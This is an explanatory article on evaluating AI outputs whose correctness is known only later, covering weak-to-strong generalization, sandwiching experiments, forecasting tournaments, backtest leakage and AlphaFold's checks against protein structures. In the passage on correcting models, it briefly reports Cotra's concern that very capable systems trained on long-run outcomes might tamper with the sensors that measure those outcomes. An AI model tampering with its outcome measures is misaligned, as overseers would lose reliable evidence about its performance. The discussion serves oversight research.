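# Delayed and retrospective ground truth for tasks humans cannot evaluate at the time

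## What is delayed ground truth, and which tasks ever get it?

Delayed ground truth is reliable evidence, available only after an AI system has acted, about whether its output was right. Forecasts are the clearest example. Suppose that in early October someone asks a language model how likely a central bank is to cut its interest rate by early January, and the model answers 70%. Nobody can grade that answer in October. An economist can judge whether the accompanying argument looks sensible, but does not know what the bank will do either. In January, anyone can look up the bank's decision and score the forecast against it.

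The delay matters because the usual way of steering language models relies on people judging outputs as they appear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that this works well while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad, but becomes unreliable when they can't, as when a model produces a million lines of complicated code. An *unsupervisable input* is a task instance on which no available human can tell a good output from a bad one when the model acts. A coding task still counts as unsupervisable if a specialist could vet the code in a month but the program has to run tomorrow.

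Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model could outperform its supervisor. They had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels to set a ceiling. The larger model nearly always outperformed its supervisor, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalization*. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling, and nearly 80% when the team added a training term that reinforced the larger model's confidence in its own predictions. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, it typically recovered roughly 10%. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities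 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traced the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. *Coverage expansion* is a narrower effect in which the trained model is right on inputs that its supervisor could not label at all, so it bears most directly on inputs that cannot be supervised. All the percentages above depend on an answer key, which Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote will not exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

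For some of those tasks a key does turn up, late.

### Resolution, latency and scoring

*Resolution* is the moment when an outcome becomes known and someone can score a past output. *Latency* is the delay between an output and the use of its true label. If a model produces an output in October, the bank decides in January, and the model's developers first use the result when they retrain in March, the latency is five months.

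Researchers who study data streams, in which examples reach a model one after another, define this delay formally. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines verification latency as the time at which a label becomes available minus the time at which its input did. An example whose label never comes has infinite latency. This convention puts late and missing labels on one scale, but someone looking at a case that is still open often cannot tell whether its label will ever come.

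The delay before ground truth arrives can be measured in decisions as well as days, and for safety purposes the number of decisions is often more informative. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) mention card fraud, where confirmation takes weeks. If a fraud model screens 10,000 payments a day and confirmation takes three weeks, it will make about 210,000 more decisions before anyone learns whether the first one was right. A model that issues one forecast a quarter may make no further forecasts in that time.

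A common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gave 90% to an event that happened, 70% to the interest-rate cut, which the bank did not make, and 20% to another event that did not happen. The gaps are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their squares, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. The rate-cut forecast accounts for about nine-tenths of that score. Lower scores are better, so this forecaster did somewhat better than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.25 whatever happened.

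The miss on the rate cut does not show that 70% was the wrong number, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. We need many resolved forecasts to measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance will happen. A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. If 30% of the events on some list occur, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but gives no information about which events are more likely than others.

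### Four groups of tasks

Tasks differ in what has to happen before anyone can grade an output.

| When the truth arrives | Examples | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Whether a program passes its tests; who won a game of chess | A computer, or the rules of the game |
| Settled on a known date | Whether a central bank cuts its rate by January; which shares rose over a year | The passing of time |
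| Settled only if someone pays | Whether a proposed drug molecule binds to its target; whether a large code base hides a serious flaw | A laboratory experiment; an expert audit |
| Never settled in useful time | Whether a research agenda for aligning AI is sound; what unemployment would have been under another economic policy | Nothing available |

The first two rows are less distinct than they look in the table. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, as Cotra remarked in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Although people can't supervise the individual moves, each game ends in a win or a loss, and that result was enough to train the program. So Go also has delayed ground truth, though the delay is short enough to overlook.

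When a task's outcome will be known on a set date, evaluating it takes little more than wording the question clearly and waiting. The outcome settles only that question. If a model says a central bank will probably cut rates in January and the bank does, that is slight evidence that the model's probability was good and almost no evidence that its explanation for the cut was right.

In the third row, someone decides whether the truth is ever established. An *expert audit* is a slow, costly check of selected outputs by people who can establish the truth, and the auditors' time limits how many outputs they can check. Refused loans also belong here, though less obviously. Prati and de Faria point out that in credit and medical screening, labels exist only for accepted candidates, so the model's own decisions determine which labels are missing. A lender could find out whether a refused applicant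 would have repaid only by granting the loan and risking the money.

The last row covers much of what people would most like to check. An alignment agenda is a research plan meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Whether it is sound depends on how systems that do not exist yet would behave. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that researchers cannot just deploy an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these show. That makes assessing an agenda a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Economic policy is hard to check because no record exists of what would have happened under the policy a country did not follow. In *Supervising AI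 on Hard Tasks*, a talk on evaluating AI output, Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

"Never in useful time" is a judgment about timing, and it can prove too pessimistic. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travels. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the theory, but too late to help anyone who had to act on it in 1860.

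### Sandwiching

Researchers who want to compare ways of overseeing AI need results before real-world outcomes are known. According to Leike, a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to judge directly, and still have some ground truth. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, since a task that people cannot judge usually has no answer key.

Cotra got round this by picking a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, hence the name *sandwiching*. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as it would under the more capable group's supervision. Cotra suggested having people who cannot code oversee a coding model, people who know little economics or physics oversee a model that answers long questions in those fields, and people who speak only one of two languages oversee a translation model.

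Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a protocol in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts question or train the model for as many rounds as they like, without any help from the experts, including anything the experts had already written. The experts evaluate the result only after the non-experts are convinced that the model performs well and stop. This closely resembles delayed ground truth for the non-experts, who must commit to a judgment when they have no straightforward way to be certain and only later find out whether it was right. The delay is artificial, however, and the experimenters can make it as short as they like.

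Their own experiment was looser than the protocol. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model that often made mistakes. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story. On MMLU, people alone averaged 57% correct, the model scored 66% with its best prompting method, and people working with the model scored 75%. On QuALITY, people alone averaged 49%, the model 67%, and people with the model 77%. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90% on MMLU and about 94% on QuALITY.

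The sample was small, with five participants on each task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers also dropped one person from each group for doing too well unaided, which they admit creates a selection effect. Participants could not retrain the model, and stored answers replaced live experts. More important for the comparison with delayed truth, the interface showed the correct answer after every question, so participants could see which strategies worked. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so this feedback probably did not inflate the scores by much. But it meant that participants did not have to judge when to trust a method without having seen any answers, which is the hardest part of the exercise.

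One of their results shows why a later check is useful even when overseers feel sure. The team pooled the participants' answers, weighting them by confidence. On 84 MMLU questions, the pooled answer reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, which the analysis treated as 99%, but 81% of those answers were right. The team could measure that gap only because they had the answer key.

Sandwiching does not directly test the case that prompted it, tasks beyond every expert, because it requires a human who already knows the answer or could work it out. Leike made this objection in his talk. Cotra replied with a reasonable conjecture, which sandwiching cannot confirm, that methods that work across many fields and levels of human skill will not suddenly fail when the model slightly surpasses the best human. A second limitation is that experimenters can have every output graded if they want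 to, whereas outside the laboratory many outputs are never shown to be right or wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a second kind of stand-in, research published after a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. The answers are known but aren't in the training data. Here too, a human found the answer first, though the people overseeing the model need not be able to find it themselves.

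### Testing a model and correcting it

A late label can be used for testing or correcting. *Testing* means scoring the stored output and leaving the model as it is. *Correcting* means changing something because of the score, such as retraining the model or adjusting the probabilities it gives. In data-stream research, a single label commonly serves both purposes, with testing first. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes a routine in which the model makes a prediction when an input arrives, and the case then waits in a queue for its label. When the label comes in, it is used to score the original prediction and then to train the model. Updates made during the wait may have taught the model to get the case right, but they do not count towards the score, because otherwise a forecaster could get credit for an October forecast that it revised in December.

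The order matters because a label that has shaped a model can no longer give an independent test of it. Burns and colleagues found that their large models tended to start copying the supervisor's mistakes as training went on, so stopping early helped. Choosing the stopping point by looking at the true labels raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points over training to the end. They called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method, because a supervisor who lacks the true labels cannot do it. With delayed ground truth, choosing the stopping point this way becomes legitimate after resolution, but the test then requires other resolved cases.

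Testing a model and correcting it also have different label requirements. A test can use fairly few labels if they are recent and typical of the cases in question, and even a very late test is still informative about the model that produced the output. Correction usually needs more labels, and they have to arrive while the model, or a successor like it, still handles the same kind of case. Estimates can be used until the labels arrive. Prati and de Faria count each pending case at the model's own stated probabilities, so a payment rated 80% likely to be fraudulent counts as 0.8 of a fraud until the true outcome is known. The error of that estimate depends on how well calibrated the model is, and checking calibration requires resolved cases.

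Cotra was wary of the second use. She found it frightening to rely entirely on medium- and long-run outcomes to train very capable systems, partly because such systems might eventually interfere with the cameras and sensors that measure those outcomes. For a model that picks shares better than any analyst, she suggested training another model with a year's hindsight about which shares rose, and using it to check whether human oversight had drawn out everything the first model could do.

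In both uses, the cases that resolve are not a random sample of the cases that matter. Easy questions may resolve sooner. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that in fraud detection, fraudulent payments are labeled quickly, while most genuine ones are labeled only after a fixed period. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 200 of them resolve, and 190 of those are correct. Accuracy on the resolved outputs is 95%, but accuracy over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Narrowing that range requires knowing why those 200 resolved and the other 800 did not.

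## What do resolved forecasts show, and can a backtest replace the wait?

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of the problem of labels that never arrive, because the organisers choose questions that should resolve within a few months and then score nearly all of them. That makes forecasting a good way to compare AI systems with people on questions that nobody can answer at the time. The comparison is still limited to questions that someone thought to ask and could word precisely.

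### How a live test works

In a live test, the organisers write each question and the rule for settling it before anyone knows the answer. They record and date every probability, and accept no changes after the question closes. They also fix the scoring formula beforehand, because someone choosing a formula after seeing the outcomes can often find one that favours a preferred entrant. A model can't have memorised the answers, since they don't exist yet.

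Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a test of this kind from January to April 2026. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots took part. These are programs that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. New questions opened every two hours, day and night, and each closed after 90 minutes. For a random sample of 100 of the 327 questions, Metaculus also collected forecasts from ten Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their record on the platform and their clear explanations. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with each other. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

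Metaculus annulled 30 questions, leaving 297 to score. The Pros had also answered 99 of these. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros had not seen, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions both groups answered. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus compares the teams on such a question by dividing the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the Pros gave 75%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. A negative score means the Pros did better, and zero means the teams did equally well.

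| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots would score −20 by giving about 65% to an outcome to which the Pros gave 80%, and −1.25 by giving it 79%. The gap had therefore become small by spring 2026, and because the interval includes zero, we cannot tell from 99 questions which team was really better.

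The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numeric ones, though these subsets were small. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Metaculus puts less weight on that ranking than on the team result, because someone is more likely to rank too high or too low by luck when there are many entrants.

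In February, Metaculus (2026) published a projection in which AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027. Progress was faster than that projection might suggest. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, explains that the projection extended the trend for simpler bots, which give a single prompt to one model. The best of Metaculus's own single-prompt bots came second in the second quarter of 2025, 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026. Several of the leading entrants now run more than one model and search several sources, so some of the recent gain probably comes from the software around the models.

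### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, temperatures and counts of armed conflict.

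AI systems passed the general public at forecasting some time ago. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. The superforecasters still led then, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was Cassi AI's. If its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. FRI says the results fit parity better than they fit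 an AI lead.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, found that the human side of this comparison comes from only 39 superforecasters, who gave their forecasts once, in July 2024. By 11 August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so FRI adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, better by 0.0047.

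Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the leaderboard shows these results on a different scale, the Brier Index, on which always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In August, Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, down from 80.3 in April. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed, but the index also depends on the difficulty of the current pool of questions, which had become harder. Comparing the two dates could therefore give the false impression that the superforecasters had got worse.

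Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that FRI was comparing improving machines with a two-year-old measurement of superforecasters who worked largely alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. FRI itself warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

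Copying the market price is a harder problem. ForecastBench supplies a price with each market question, taken ten days before the forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus compared the results of baseline models that FRI runs with and without the price. The models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the supplied price unchanged would have scored 70.93, and three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better.

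The superforecasters also saw the prices, and both they and Cassi finished above that line. A high score on market questions can therefore reflect real skill, but most of the score may come from the people who traded on the market. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, suggest giving systems the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much they improve on it. That improvement is more relevant to anyone who hopes to use AI forecasts where no market exists.

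On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal open forecasting competition, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winner in what he estimates was under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. The cup had hundreds of entrants, but they were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Its scoring also rewards entrants for being close to the truth for longest, which probably favours programs that can check the news all day. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen likened such tournament results to exhibition matches, although he thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

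### How many questions separate two forecasters

All these comparisons depend on having enough resolved questions. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and for each one we subtract one forecaster's Brier score from the other's. Let D be the true average difference and s the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from question to question. The number of questions needed is then roughly

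n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / D)²

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size D.

The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was 0.02. With s = 0.15, confirming a gap of that size takes (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441 questions. Each halving of the gap quadruples that number, so a gap of 0.01 takes 1,764 questions, and the comparison needs many more questions as AI systems catch up. At the same s, Cassi's lead of 0.0047 on market questions would take about 8,000 shared questions to confirm, but Cassi and the superforecasters have no questions in common.

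The same formula works for the Metaculus scores. The confidence interval for spring 2026 implies a standard deviation of about 18 points, so confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take around 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 seasons with 99 shared questions each. Confirming the previous year's 20-point gap would have taken only about 35 questions, even though scores varied more that season. Live tests can detect large differences in a few months, but the models may be obsolete before the tests can detect small ones.

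The formula also holds only if questions are independent, and often they aren't. A presidential election can affect the answers to dozens of questions about student loans, trade and appointments. If questions come in groups of m that share a cause, and r is the correlation between score differences within a group, a standard correction multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the required number rises from 441 to 838.

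When many questions depend on the same cause, forecasters can also gain by gambling on it. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin that determines whether a long series of other coins lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. A forecaster who doesn't know how the hidden coin fell should say 50% for every flip, which earns an average logarithmic score of −0.69, where higher is better. Someone who always says two-thirds earns −0.64 if the guess about the hidden coin is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. This gamble scores worse on average but beats the forecaster who says 50% about half the time. If a contest has gamblers on both sides, one of them will almost certainly win. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides every result.

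On a leaderboard with hundreds of entries, some will do well by luck. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due. 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better in an uncorrected test. That result deserves more weight than if they had just come top of the list, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

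Average Brier scores can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better average, about 0.10. Someone mainly worried about rare disasters would still prefer the first forecaster.

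### Backtests and how they leak

A *backtest* avoids the wait by using events that have already happened. The tester chooses a past date, gives the system only what people knew then, asks about later events, and scores the answers at once. On ForecastBench, by contrast, a new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days. Developers can also change a system's instructions and rerun a backtest with the same questions as often as they like, which is impossible with a person who remembers the answers.

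Backtests are difficult because they must keep out information from after the forecast date. Outcomes can leak in through search, which forecasting systems need. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January–September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments can contain newer material.

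Even if every page is correctly dated, search results can hint at later events, because today's search engines rank old pages using current information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A tester can instead search a stored collection of reliably dated pages, using a simple word-matching method or a ranking model from the period. This prevents most of the leakage, but the search results may be much worse than those a live system would get, so the backtest may underestimate the system's performance.

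Leaks through the choice of questions are easier to miss. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a tester in 2025 includes the question because it has resolved. A model can work out the answer from the test date, without any information about her health, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could only have resolved earlier if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

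Questions that testers write from later news reports have a different flaw. They can hint at their own answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked that beforehand, so the question's existence suggests the answer is yes. To measure how much such clues help a model, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the dataset's four-option questions, without access to news. It reached up to 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the same kind of model reached 55%, against a baseline of 50%.

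Researchers can correct for early resolution by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. For questions written from the news, some researchers add altered versions with the opposite answer. Paleka and colleagues consider this a partial fix, because the questions remain too specific. Questions that people wrote before the event are safer, but there are fewer of them.

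Models may also contain information from after their stated knowledge cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and by default the model responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They can't be sure this was a leak, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. They advise using only events from after the model's release, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. Telling a model to ignore later information is not an adequate substitute, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to pretend ignorance showed a 52% gap in Brier score.

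Training on past events can also leak answers through the order of the examples. A model that has just learned who won an election can easily "predict" who won the primaries. Sorting the examples by date prevents this, but the model has then already learned about events up to the day before each one it predicts, so it mostly practises forecasting a day ahead rather than a year ahead. Paleka and colleagues offer no complete solution, but they would like a method that penalises memorising events while rewarding better forecasting.

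Even a clean backtest covers a shrinking period, because developers now release models sooner after the knowledge cutoff and replace them sooner after release. This leaves fewer events between the cutoff and the present to test on, and those events resolve quickly, so long-range forecasts remain mostly untested.

### Do backtest results hold up?

Paleka and colleagues claim only that leaks could have inflated published results, not that they did. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes one backtested result that did not hold up when another researcher informally tried the system on different questions. In 2024, Phan and colleagues had reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for the system, against 0.0952 for the human crowd, on 177 Metaculus questions. The system's raw forecasts scored 0.0999, and it beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that the researchers did not apply to the human forecasts.

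A later system, AIA Forecaster, did better under scrutiny. On two resolved ForecastBench rounds, it had a Brier score of 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, and its developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. It scored 0.1002 in a live test on 64 prediction-market questions in August 2025, but its developers acknowledged that this was too few questions to distinguish it from the market. Another system, Foresight-32B, learned from past events and beat a much larger model on backtested Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.179 against 0.211. It later ranked first on a live sports-forecasting leaderboard.

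So a backtest with a strict cutoff seems to give some information about live performance. It is most useful for choosing between versions of the same system, because leaks may affect both versions similarly. It is much weaker evidence that a system equals the best human forecasters, because the humans made their forecasts with no chance of a leak and the claimed margins are small. A few contaminated questions could easily produce a margin of 0.003, like AIA Forecaster's over the superforecasters.

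Scoring a model against human forecasts instead of outcomes also avoids the wait, but this has failed at least once. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to match the platform's community forecasts more closely. The new prompt did better than the old one against those forecasts, but in the live tournament of autumn 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while the old prompt averaged 4.71. Metaculus lists several possible reasons but has tested none of them. Whatever the cause, the quick comparison with community forecasts did not reveal that the new prompt would make live forecasts worse.

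### Conditional questions and research results

Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a particular party wins an election, which ordinary forecasting questions don't provide. If the party loses, that forecast never resolves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with FRI researchers, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The researchers expected gradual improvement and were working on a new test.

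Whether the party's victory would cause the recession is a causal question, and like other causal questions about economic policy, it never resolves. FRI is trying to address this with Freeciv, an open clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see how the outcomes differ. This provides ground truth about what would have happened only within the game, but it may still show how much accuracy drops from ordinary to conditional to causal forecasts.

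The judgments that matter most for AI safety often concern research, and finished research can also serve as a backtest. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, suggest several experiments using research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff. In one, an AI agent would receive a project's records up to some point, including meeting notes, intermediate documents and code, and researchers would compare how well the agent and human researchers continued the work. In another, non-experts would work with AI agents on a research problem that had already been solved, and the experimenters would vary how the team divided and reviewed the work. Because the experimenters would know the answer, they could see which arrangements led people to it and which led them to a convincing mistake.

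They also propose testing whether agents can predict sets of correlated events. For example, a safety assessment may cite ten papers that all find a new model safe. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent studies would, and an agent that treats them as independent will be overconfident. Forecasting questions with a shared cause pose the same problem, but here the error affects a decision about releasing a model rather than a tournament score.

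Developers may prefer to run some of these experiments on weaker models with earlier cutoffs, because many more research results have appeared since those cutoffs. This would increase the sample size, but the models tested would differ more from the ones developers plan to use. The leaks in forecasting backtests probably have counterparts here. Journals tend to publish experiments that worked, much as newspapers report events that happened, so a model could score well by always predicting success. Records of a project may also hint at its result, since researchers usually write more about ideas they went on to pursue. Laboratories could avoid most of these leaks by asking models to predict planned experiments before they are run, and including those that fail. They would have to wait for the results, but only for days or weeks in the case of many machine-learning experiments.

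## What have later experiments and proofs shown about AI outputs?

Since 1994, structural biologists have collected predictions of protein shapes before publishing the measured shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Nobody can tell by looking at a predicted shape whether the real protein folds that way, but a laboratory can measure the real shape.

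### Blind prediction of protein structures

Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) asks research groups to predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet made public. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, experimenters tell the organisers about a structure before it goes into the Protein Data Bank, the public archive. The organisers release only the amino acid sequence, and independent assessors score the predictions blind. Groups wait months for the results. Predictions for the latest round closed on 11 September 2026, and CASP (2026) scheduled the results for the day before its conference on 30 November.

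*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 groups made over 128,000 submissions in the 2024 round, which assessors compared with 101 targets. Nobody could fit a prediction to the answer, because it was not public. Outsiders did the scoring, so groups could not report only their successes. The reference structures came mostly from X-rays and electron microscopes, so a model's errors could not affect the structures used to check it. Disputes over AI discoveries in other fields often start because one of these safeguards is missing.

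In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. The best predictions that year had a median score above 90 on a 100-point measure of how closely the predicted backbone follows the measured one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no further gain in 2024, probably because the remaining differences are about the size of the experimental errors.

The same methods did much worse on related problems. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that for complexes of several proteins, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. Predictions for RNA were poor unless a similar structure was already known. Predictions of how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the measurements, and giving participants the measured structures did not help.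 Without these later checks, someone impressed by AlphaFold's predictions for single proteins might have trusted it equally on these other problems.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how accurate the predicted shape is around that amino acid, so later experiments can test both the prediction and the score.

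Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold predictions with X-ray data on 102 proteins. X-ray crystallography produces a map of where the electrons are, and researchers fit atoms into it to get the published structure. That fitting involves judgment, so a mismatch between the prediction and the published structure might be the researcher's error. The team therefore used maps computed without any information from the published structures. They did use AlphaFold predictions to make the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The published structures still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

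The table gives the errors in the position of each amino acid's central carbon atom, in ångströms (Å). A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The ranking is clearly informative, and Terwilliger and colleagues note that DeepMind's own tests had found the scores unbiased. But one in ten of the positions predicted with the most confidence was off by more than 2 Å. Some of this error is unavoidable because proteins bend. When laboratories crystallise the same protein in two different ways, about 5% of positions differ by that much. Some also occurs when a prediction gets the internal shape of a whole section right but tilts the section, an error the confidence score was never designed to measure.

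The errors also affected important parts of the proteins. The papers describing the 102 structures discussed 733 individual amino acids. For 53 of these amino acids (7%), AlphaFold's side chain, the part that sticks out from the backbone, was clearly incompatible with the data, the same rate as for amino acids in general. Such errors matter to a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket, though a biologist using a prediction to see roughly how two proteins are related can probably ignore them.

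### When the experiment was wrong

Sometimes the later ground truth itself needed correcting. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 averaged 0.88 out of 1 but scored only 0.47 on target T1029, a bacterial protein. The laboratory had measured the structure by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which detects pairs of atoms that are close together. In *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) checked how well the laboratory's structure and the predictions fitted the NMR data. They used a score that is 0 for a random chain and 1 for the best fit the data allow, and accurate structures usually score above 0.60. The laboratory's structure scored 0.27 at best, and more than half of the submitted predictions fitted the data better.

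The original analysis had left out many signals that were hard to assign to particular atoms. Members of the original team and the assessors reanalyzed the spectra, using the AlphaFold2 prediction as a guide, and produced a revised structure that scored 0.66 to 0.69. AlphaFold2's score rose from 0.47 to about 0.90 when its prediction was compared with the revised structure.

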